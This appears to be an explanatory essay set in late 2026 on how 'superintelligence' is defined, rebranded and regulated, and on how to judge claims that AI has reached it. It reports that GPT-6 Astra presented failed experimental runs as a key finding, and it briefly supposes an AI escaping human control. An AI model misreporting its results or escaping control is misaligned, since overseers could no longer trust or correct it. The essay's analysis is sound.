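The history of the name suggests that Trump chose it because he disliked the old one, although he also calls it "much more accurate", which suggests that he thinks it describes what the machines can do. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence", and on 22 September 2026 he announced "Super Intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations. Stanciuc reports that it beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes in a poll on Trump's social network, but the poll isn't evidence of what the machines can do.

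### The 60-day deadline

The borrowed definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities described in the purpose section. In the proposal, he had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and include any necessary changes to other laws that mention AI.

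Kratsios doesn't appear to have published a proposal by early December, but the order required him only to send it to the president, so he may have met the deadline. On 6 December Giella still gave the existing AI statute as the source of the definition. A proposal alone would not have changed that, because the borrowed definition applies until the president or Congress replaces it.

If the new definition covers everything that the AI definition covers, "Super Intelligence" will remain a label. If it requires a high level of ability, most of the systems that agencies now call "SI" will no longer qualify, and the agencies will need another term for them, the obvious one being "AI".

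The capabilities in the purpose section don't help much with setting a threshold. They include amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity, which ordinary software, such as a good word processor, might also do. A drafter who wanted a threshold would have to take it from elsewhere, such as one of the research definitions.

### California, Congress and the agencies

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a contrary order on 30 September. Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* reports that state agencies must keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it, unless that would conflict with the law. Newsom's order isn't a claim about ability either. Under the two orders, if a federal office and a California office bought the same translation program, the federal office would call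 it "SI" and the California office would call it "AI".

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described a narrower use on 1 December, when he predicted that from 2027 Congress would say "SI" only about an advanced language model "that is close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". This use is informative because most AI systems wouldn't qualify. But Lieu didn't say where the bar is, and "close to" would let people use the term for a model that hasn't reached it. He also limited the term to language models, although none of the research definitions requires a superintelligence to be one.

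Federal agencies have mostly complied with the order, but Giella found both terms in use, sometimes on the same page. The State Department describes Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", and then uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and six of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. This mixed use is good evidence that the agencies treat the terms as synonyms, since the subject of the State Department's page stays the same when the term changes.

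Misreading the label can produce absurd results. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*, FBI director Kash Patel wrote a November post that mentioned both an "AI working group" and a 605% surge in the bureau's use of "super intelligence". If the term were read as a threshold claim, the post would mean that the FBI already had superintelligences and was now using them about seven times as much.

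The US Census Bureau may have tested the label on the public without intending to. It runs a survey of businesses every two weeks, which now refers to "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives these results for whether firms use it in any part of their business:

| Answer | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November 2026 |
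|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

If firms had taken the term to mean a machine far more intelligent than people, almost none should have answered yes. The share answering yes barely changed, which suggests that most firms using AI understood the term as a label, presumably with help from the note. The increase in "do not know" answers could mean that the wording confused some of the others. It could also have another cause, because it isn't clear from the survey's files when the new wording began or whether the two sets of results are comparable.

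The label could also spread to company accounts. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis. Opponents could also challenge it in court as compelled speech. Under such a rule, investors could not tell how capable a company's products were from the term "super intelligence" in its filing, and a company that thought it had built a superintelligence would need another way to say so.

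Spelling is a weak clue to a writer's meaning. The order's term is two capitalised words, while the technology industry usually writes one lowercase word. Listeners can't hear the difference, and journalists often change the spelling, as Newsweek did with "superintelligence rebrand" in the headline of Giella's article. The date and the publisher are better clues. In a federal document dated after 29 September 2026, "Super Intelligence" should be read as "AI" unless the document states a level of ability.

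### Company names and company goals

In autumn 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX switched from "AI" to "super intelligence" when speaking to investors. The chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI", according to a CNBC report that Tom's Guide summarises. This difference in wording isn't a reason to conclude that Meta's systems had passed a level that Alphabet's hadn't.

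Musk has also agreed to rename SpaceX's AI business from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the change doesn't affect the technology or the business. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026), a Greek report, says that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, prefers "SI" because "artificial" makes him think of artificial sweeteners. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI ruled out changing his company's name but said that the company already talks a lot about superintelligence and will continue to. Altman uses the word for the future systems that OpenAI hopes to build.

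Several companies had adopted the word in that sense well before the order, and their own descriptions of it differ.

The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Their founding statement described superintelligence as "within reach" and made a safe one the company's only goal and product, but did not specify a level of ability or a date. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever compared what he had in mind to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to do any job. By most of the research definitions, such a machine would not be a superintelligence when first switched on, because it would not yet be better than the best people at their work. It might become one after learning enough jobs. The company could therefore finish the product Sutskever described before that product met Bostrom's definition.

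In July 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. This requires more breadth than Bostrom's "practically every field", although "surpasses" requires no particular margin. A letter he published the same day describes the purpose of "personal superintelligence", which would help each person pursue their own goals, create things and be a better friend. An assistant could do all of that while falling far short of the level of capability in the definition he gave investors. If Meta announces that "personal superintelligence" is available, readers will need to check which of the two descriptions the product meets.

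Meta's use of the word became harder to follow in autumn 2026, because Zuckerberg was now using it in two senses. The company's research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, took its name before Trump's order, and Business Insider observed, according to InfoCom, that this use referred more to the future of AI. When Zuckerberg says "super intelligence" on an earnings call, he may mean either future AI or the AI Meta sells today. Readers have to apply the replacement test to each sentence, because the speaker and the company are the same in both cases.

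Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" is a goal with an unusual definition. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, introduced the phrase in November 2025 for very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits. He expected it to work on particular problems and tend towards a single field, such as medical diagnosis. Almost all the research definitions require breadth, so a system that excelled only at diagnosis would not qualify. The "Levels of AGI" grid would class it as a superhuman narrow system, alongside chess engines. Microsoft could therefore announce a medical superintelligence that fits Suleyman's description but that most other people would not consider a superintelligence.

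Suleyman's definition also requires the system to serve people, a condition unrelated to ability. A machine that escaped human control would still be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, but it wouldn't be a humanist superintelligence under Suleyman's.

Microsoft's chief executive said "AI" when he discussed the current business with investors, while the company reserves "superintelligence" for something it is trying to build.

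### A petition, a draft treaty and a bill

Campaigners also use the word to frame their demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people had signed it by the end of the year. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories assert that leading companies are trying to reach this level, but not that any system has reached it.

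A law based on the statement would have to define "development". A regulator couldn't rely on testing finished systems, because by the time a test identified one as superintelligent, the ban would already have been broken. The law would have to prohibit an earlier step, such as a type of research or a large training run.

The conditions for lifting the ban would also need numerical thresholds and someone to decide whether they had been met. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean 70% of researchers or 95%, and the result might depend on whether the organisers asked AI developers, safety researchers or scientists in general. "Strong public buy-in" could be measured by a referendum in one country or by opinion polls across the world.

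A draft treaty from November 2025 shows how to write an enforceable rule without having to measure superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. They define ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Like Good's definition, this one is impossible to meet literally, because some tasks have a ceiling. But the main restrictions don't depend on the definition. They limit the amount of computation that developers use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

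- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility.

If each H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one. The limit on chips would therefore make an illegal training run on one unmonitored cluster very slow, but someone could still carry out a run that needed approval without asking for it.

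An inspector could enforce these limits without judging how intelligent a system is, but the limits don't closely match the point at which a system becomes superintelligent. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is four times the upper limit, yet the model was nowhere near superintelligent by their definition. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

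A fixed limit could also become too lenient as training methods improve. If developers tripled what they get out of the same computation every year, then after four years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one 81 times larger would today. The treaty therefore lets its members change the limits and restricts research that leads towards ASI.

Unlike the computation limits, the research restrictions require officials to have some idea of what ASI is and how people might build it, because they have to decide whether a project leads towards it. An improvement in how language models use memory might bring ASI closer, or it might just make translation cheaper. To enforce the restrictions, the treaty would need a list of prohibited topics or a body with the authority to rule on individual projects. The whole treaty would also need the agreement of the United States and China, and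 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

A bill in the US Congress would make the word "superintelligence" a legal threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported the proposal on 23 September 2026, six days before Trump signed his order. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define artificial superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

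This definition is much easier to meet than the usual ones, because a machine only has to "match" humans and "a broad range" is far less than "virtually all". That puts the bill's definition closer to most definitions of AGI. It doesn't specify which humans the machine has to match. The ban might cover AI systems already on sale if the standard is average adults, but it would cover much less if the standard is the best specialists. A court would also have to decide how broad "a broad range" is.

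The low threshold might be deliberate, since a ban that begins only when a machine is far ahead of everyone may begin too late. A headline about a "superintelligence ban" would still mislead a reader who knew only Bostrom's definition.

The bill and the order also give the same term very different meanings within one government. A spam filter counts as a Super Intelligence under the order, while under the bill someone could go to prison for building an artificial superintelligence. The two wouldn't conflict in law, because the bill has its own definition and the order's definition doesn't apply where the law provides another. But people reading about them in the news could easily confuse the two meanings.

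### Whether a loose word does more good than harm

The case for using the word loosely is that people may need to discuss a danger or a goal before they can measure it. Researchers at Google DeepMind admit that nobody could run the comparison their own definition of ASI requires. If campaigners waited for an agreed test, superintelligence might be built before they had one. A loose word also makes it easier for people to act together. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon, and they would probably not have agreed on how many fields a system must outperform humans in, or by how much.

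"Artificial intelligence" is a good precedent. When McCarthy coined the term in 1955, it named something researchers hoped to build, and nobody had set a threshold for achieving it. The term still gave a new field a name and a direction. McCarthy later thought "computational intelligence" would have been more apt, but the field managed well enough with the original name.

Critics of the new term argue that it is so loose that a goal can be mistaken for an achievement. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls the term "just marketing" and says AI developers have every interest in grand names. It also quotes the ethicist Simon Coghlan, who says the term exaggerates what AI can do now. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports a milder criticism, that the government's term is more aspirational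 than accurate.

Two statements that each seem harmless can lead to a false conclusion when a term changes meaning between them. A White House spokeswoman has said that the United States is "the world leader in Super Intelligence", and Trump has said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins". The first is plausible if the term means AI. The second makes most sense if it means a machine so far ahead of people that its owner could dominate everyone else. Someone who hears both might conclude that the United States already has a decisive advantage, which doesn't follow.

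McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" began as a name for machines with every feature of intelligence, and US law now applies it to any system that makes automated predictions. If the meaning of "superintelligence" broadens in the same way, people who want to forecast, build or ban the original thing will need a new word for it, including those who benefit most from a loose definition.

The objections are much stronger for some uses than for others. Few people will be misled by the name of a research team or by a petition about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Readers are more likely to be misled when they expect a measurement, as in a business survey, a company's accounts or a product description. There, the writer should use "AI" or state the level.

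A writer reporting somebody else's use of the word can usually prevent confusion with one extra clause:

- "The department announced awards for research on AI, which federal agencies now call 'Super Intelligence'."
- "Meta aims to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way."
- "The bill would ban AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, which its sponsors call superintelligence."

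## Judging a claim that AI has already reached superintelligence

About six of the 103 AI researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought that superintelligence already existed. By December, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, which supports their view, but leading models were also failing at ordinary office work, which counts against it. Whether they are right depends on how superintelligence is defined.

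Anyone can check a claim of this kind in five steps:

1. Name the system and its version. If one model proves theorems and another designs buildings, neither has shown that it can do both.
2. Name the definition.
3. List the fields that the definition covers before looking at any results.
4. Find the best evidence in each field. A comparison with people doing the same tasks is the most useful kind.
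5. Report the weakest field as well as the strongest.

The last step matters most when a definition says "all" or "virtually all", because a system with an excellent average can still fail in several fields.

### Where AI is ahead

AI's strongest field in late 2026 is mathematics, together with theoretical computer science, which studies how many steps a problem takes to solve. AI settled four famous questions there within seven months:

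- **The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.
- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and the hypothesis held that every method needs exponentially many. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October with faster algorithms. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that a computer has checked OpenAI's proof.
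- **VP ≠ VNP.** The permanent of a square table of numbers has the same formula as its determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Determinants are quick to compute. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that permanents are not, because the number of additions and multiplications grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes the result, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s.
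- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This conjecture from 1859 concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz credits the November proof to Claude, Anthropic's model, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. It ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

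These results are strong evidence that AI is now better than any human at finding proofs for some hard, precisely stated problems. Excellent mathematicians had failed to settle any of the four, and computers have checked the last three proofs line by line.

The case is weaker for mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to one another, and a proof of 17.4 million lines explains very little to a human reader. The list leaves out every problem the models tried and failed to solve, so it shows what they can do at their best but not how often they succeed.

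AI is also strong in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. But to show that the model is superhuman, someone would also have to test the best human hackers on the same network.

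### Where AI is behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing whether models can do its own staff's work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks from the October round, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch grades the results against its requirements for human employees, and a score of 100% means it would be happy to hand the task over to a model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

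*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% is still a fail, because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a person who understood their own experiment would not have done.

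Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by humans. They did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

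Epoch's standard is much lower than any definition of superintelligence requires. Epoch's employees are skilled, but a model only has to produce work that Epoch would accept from them, while Bostrom's 1998 definition requires it to do much more than the best human brains can. A model that scored 100% on every task would have matched competent staff at one small organisation.

The second important study tests much easier things. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 elementary questions to 18 models. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers measured performance in two ways:

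- On a single try at each question, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time.
- When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People also make mistakes when they answer many easy questions, and Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people, not necessarily everyone, can do. The 85.8% is therefore evidence that the models are unreliable, but we would need people's scores under the same rule to know how far the models are behind them.

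The questions are also not a fair sample of easy questions. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong and people would find it shocking for an AI to fail it. So the models are probably more reliable on everyday questions than on these.

The researchers wrote questions that models got wrong in the spring. This selection matters less for judging whether AI is superintelligent, because a single real weakness can keep AI from meeting a definition that covers every field. Here the weakness is visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Yudkowsky's test for a superintelligence was that people shouldn't be able to predict its errors, but newer models still got some of the questions wrong in November, mostly in the same area.

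Other tests fill in more of the list:

- **Professional documents.** Google DeepMind and the testing company Artificial Analysis set models 200 tasks from 83 occupations, such as checking the plans of a five-storey building for inconsistencies. Each would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. According to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), a Polish report, Fable 5.2 came first by meeting 56.6% of the harder requirements.
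- **Freelance projects.** The Remote Labor Index compares AI's work on paid projects, such as animation and architecture, with what a professional delivered. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found the work of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, at least as good in 15.8% of projects.
- **Personal errands.** ShellBench gives AI agents a simulated inbox, calendar and set of receipts, and runs each task three times. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, completed fewer than half of the tasks on all three runs. In one task, agents failed to allow for collecting a child from school 79.5% of the time.
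- **Physical work.** Nine models each controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra won with 61 successes in 100 attempts, but no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

The failure at laundry is the most striking but the easiest to dismiss. Most definitions of superintelligence cover only cognitive fields, so an AI without a body might still qualify even if it couldn't do laundry. Failures at planning an experiment or checking a set of plans are harder to dismiss because both tasks are clearly cognitive.

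### Why the profile is jagged

This jagged profile arises partly because some tests count a system's best attempt while others count its typical or worst one. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts, and in mathematics a program like Lean can pick out the correct proof. But a model that pays each bill correctly 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 500 bills all right, and the ones it pays correctly don't make up for the ones it gets wrong.

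*Humanity's First Exam* shows the same contrast within one set of questions. The five best models could answer every family of questions, succeeding at least once in four tries, but they didn't succeed on every try.

Checking is also easier in some fields than in others. No program can assess a chart as clearly as Lean checks a proof. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that need judgement or involve picking up a style from examples. When they asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style, it included so much information that the graphic was hard to read.

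Some of the jaggedness comes from the test's set-up. A model works inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. Depending on which score they saw, a reader could conclude that the model had mastered the games or was a long way from doing so.

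A low score may therefore mean that nobody has yet found the right harness, and defenders of current AI can fairly say that it is better in its weak fields than its scores suggest. But writing a harness is programming, and a system far better than the best engineers should be able to notice what harness it needs and build it. If people still have to do this, the system is probably not superintelligent at programming.

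Here is the profile with the systems named:

| Field | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | OpenAI and Anthropic models, some of them internal | Settled four famous open problems |
| Breaking into networks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 successes in 12 attempts |
| Working out unfamiliar games | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Easy questions, answered consistently | The five best models | 85.8% on average |
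| Epoch's research and design work | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 82% of requirements, with no task fully acceptable |
| Professional documents | Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% of the harder requirements |
| Freelance projects | Claude Fable 5 | As good as a professional's in 15.8% of projects |

The percentages measure different things, so the order of the rows isn't a ranking. The table also combines the best results of several systems, which makes "AI" look better than any one of them.

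### Who says that the level has been reached

Some of the strongest claims about current systems apply only to certain fields. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who says that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Alex Turner's remark about superintelligence at mathematics is similar. Both claims compare AI with the best people but require it to surpass them in only one or a few fields. They are right by that standard, but chess programs also met it decades ago.

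People who deny that AI has reached superintelligence require broader abilities. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to count even as AGI. They therefore agree with Brown about what current models can do, but disagree with the six people in the Cybernews poll about whether AI has reached superintelligence, unless those six had a narrower definition in mind.

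Mowshowitz thinks Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what a user wants. Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly requires general wisdom and social skills, so if Mowshowitz is right, Astra does not meet that definition.

Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, in One Useful Thing, defines AGI before giving a verdict, which makes the verdict easy to judge. He defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and he concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. The model turned a small keyboard into a games console on its first try, although he knew of no public instructions for this. It also wrote a research paper on company registration fees that was, on a first read, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper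 ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When it rebuilt a famous literature course as a website, its first version was accurate but dull, and it didn't detect the dullness until he complained.

If Fable 5.2 falls short of most experts at some of these tasks, it can't be far ahead of the best experts at virtually all of them. But authors differ on how far superintelligence is above AGI. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that only matches experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. That is very close to Mollick's definition of AGI, so a machine he calls "almost AGI" could also be close to what they would consider a low form of superintelligence.

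OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about history, since Brockman didn't say that Astra had passed a test for AGI. Bauschard's verdict was "Proto-AGI", partly because he saw no public evidence of open-ended invention. The proofs of October and November weaken that reason, but they don't affect his other one, that Astra hadn't been shown to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

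This table applies several definitions to the evidence:

| What the definition requires | Has AI met it by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Better than the best people in some field | Yes, at finding certain kinds of proof |
| As good as most experts at most computer tasks (Mollick's AGI) | Almost, in Mollick's judgement |
| Far better than the best minds in many very general domains (Bostrom's third chapter) | Probably not, because finding proofs is a specialised skill, though "many" and "very general" are open to argument |
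| Much better than the best brains in practically every field (Bostrom, 1998) | No publicly tested system has |
| Better than huge groups of experts at virtually all tasks (Google DeepMind) | No publicly tested system has |

The answer changes from yes to no as definitions require AI to be ahead in more fields. If AI were about equally capable in every field, the number of fields would hardly matter, because a system that was ahead in one would be ahead in most of the others. AI also doesn't have to meet the definitions in the table's order, since a new model could improve in many fields at once and meet several definitions on the same day.

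### Two common mistakes

Superhuman ability in one field is not superintelligence. The two are easily confused in mathematics, because a person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could surely also learn to plan a small experiment. The same shouldn't be assumed of a machine. GPT-6 Astra, for example, misread its own failed runs. A writer can avoid the confusion by naming the field, as in "superhuman at proving theorems". Calling AI stupid because it can't do laundry also wrongly judges its general ability from one task.

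The other mistake is to raise the bar each time a system reaches it. A critic might say in January that a real superintelligence would solve a famous open problem, and then, after an AI solves it, say in December that it would also have to write a good novel. If the standard keeps changing like this, no achievement will ever be enough. The critic may have learned in between that the first test was a poor one. An honest critic would then say that AI has met the January standard and explain why that standard was wrong.

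Test designers make tests harder for a good reason, which is to find out what AI still can't do. Epoch removed a chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to the remaining tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* kept only questions that at least one model in its trial got wrong, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to send in more questions that today's models fail. AI will keep failing tests like these for as long as people can find questions or tasks it gets wrong, so failing the latest test is weak evidence about how far AI has come.

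A fixed test is better for measuring progress. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent matched professionals on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 has since matched them on 15.8%, although the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better software to work with. The standard for success is still a paid professional's work, so a change in the standard can't explain the rise.

Searching for failures could eventually provide the best evidence for superintelligence. If thousands of people spent a year looking for a cognitive task on which the best humans still beat a particular system, and found none, that would be more convincing than any test score.

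### Models that outsiders can't test

Most of the evidence of weakness comes from models that the public can use, while at least two of the four mathematical results came from internal models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Fable 5.2's charts and GPT-6.2 Astra's experiments don't show how well those unreleased models would do the same work.

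Even tests of released models can use a different version from the one the public gets. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in public use, so a subscriber who asked for the same break-in might get a refusal. The test still shows what the underlying model can do.

Some internal evidence suggests caution about what the hidden models can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. But these figures cover the work that staff gave to AI, and staff may not have used their company's strongest model. Naam also had little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't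 published comparable figures.

A careful writer should therefore limit the verdict to systems that someone outside the developer has tested. The evidence supports the claim that no publicly tested AI system had met Bostrom's 1998 definition by early December 2026. The broader claim that superintelligence does not exist also covers unreleased models, which only the companies that hold them can check.

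## Checking that a famous prediction was made, and in what words

People who doubt that superintelligence is close often point to earlier predictions that failed. This argument depends on what the earlier researchers predicted, and the famous quotations aren't always a good guide to that. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many predictions and read them in context. He concluded that some of AI's founders did expect human-level machines within a couple of decades, and that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. But he also found that the hype in some of the best-known predictions is commonly exaggerated, and that later accounts often differ from the originals.

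Checking a quotation takes five steps:

1. Find the first printed source. Searching for an unusual run of words works better than searching for the speaker's name.
2. Read the paragraph around the quotation, and any earlier passage that it refers back to.
3. Work out whose words they are. They could be the speaker's own, a reporter's version or a later author's summary.
4. Look for a denial or a correction, including one made years later.
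5. State in the citation what kind of source it is, such as the speaker's own book, a magazine interview or a friend's recollection.

Four famous quotations about machine intelligence each go wrong at a different step.

### Minsky's three to eight years

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supposedly predicted in 1970 that a machine would match an average person within three to eight years. The first printed source is an article by the journalist Brad Darrach in Life (1970) about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him, "with quiet certitude", to expect a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. If Minsky said this, he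 was predicting AGI by 1978 and something like superintelligence within about a year of it.

Only Darrach's article supports the quotation, and Minsky denied it. Muehlhauser collects the evidence from three books. Daniel Crevier's history of AI reports that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck's history mentions a long rebuttal. Decades later, Minsky called the quotation "made up" in an interview that forms the second chapter of *HAL's Legacy*, edited by Stork (1998). Muehlhauser dates the book to 1997, so a citation should name the edition.

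There are good reasons to distrust the whole article. It opens with Darrach watching Shakey roll down a corridor, find a platform and push a ramp up against it. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that his team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. If Raphael was right, Darrach invented a scene he claimed to have watched. Crevier adds that the robot could barely manage straight corridors. Darrach also misspelled its name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

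Raphael and Minsky weren't neutral witnesses, because the article had embarrassed their field. But the timing of Minsky's denial makes it more credible. According to Crevier, he denied the statement when it appeared, about three years before the earliest date it gave, so he wasn't disowning a forecast that had already failed.

Minsky's later account of what he had believed is weaker evidence. In the interview he called his view "realism" and summed it up with John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing this remark is from 1981, so it doesn't show what Minsky thought in 1970. Nor does the earliest source he could find for McCarthy making a similar remark, which is from 1977 and gives a range of five to 500 years.

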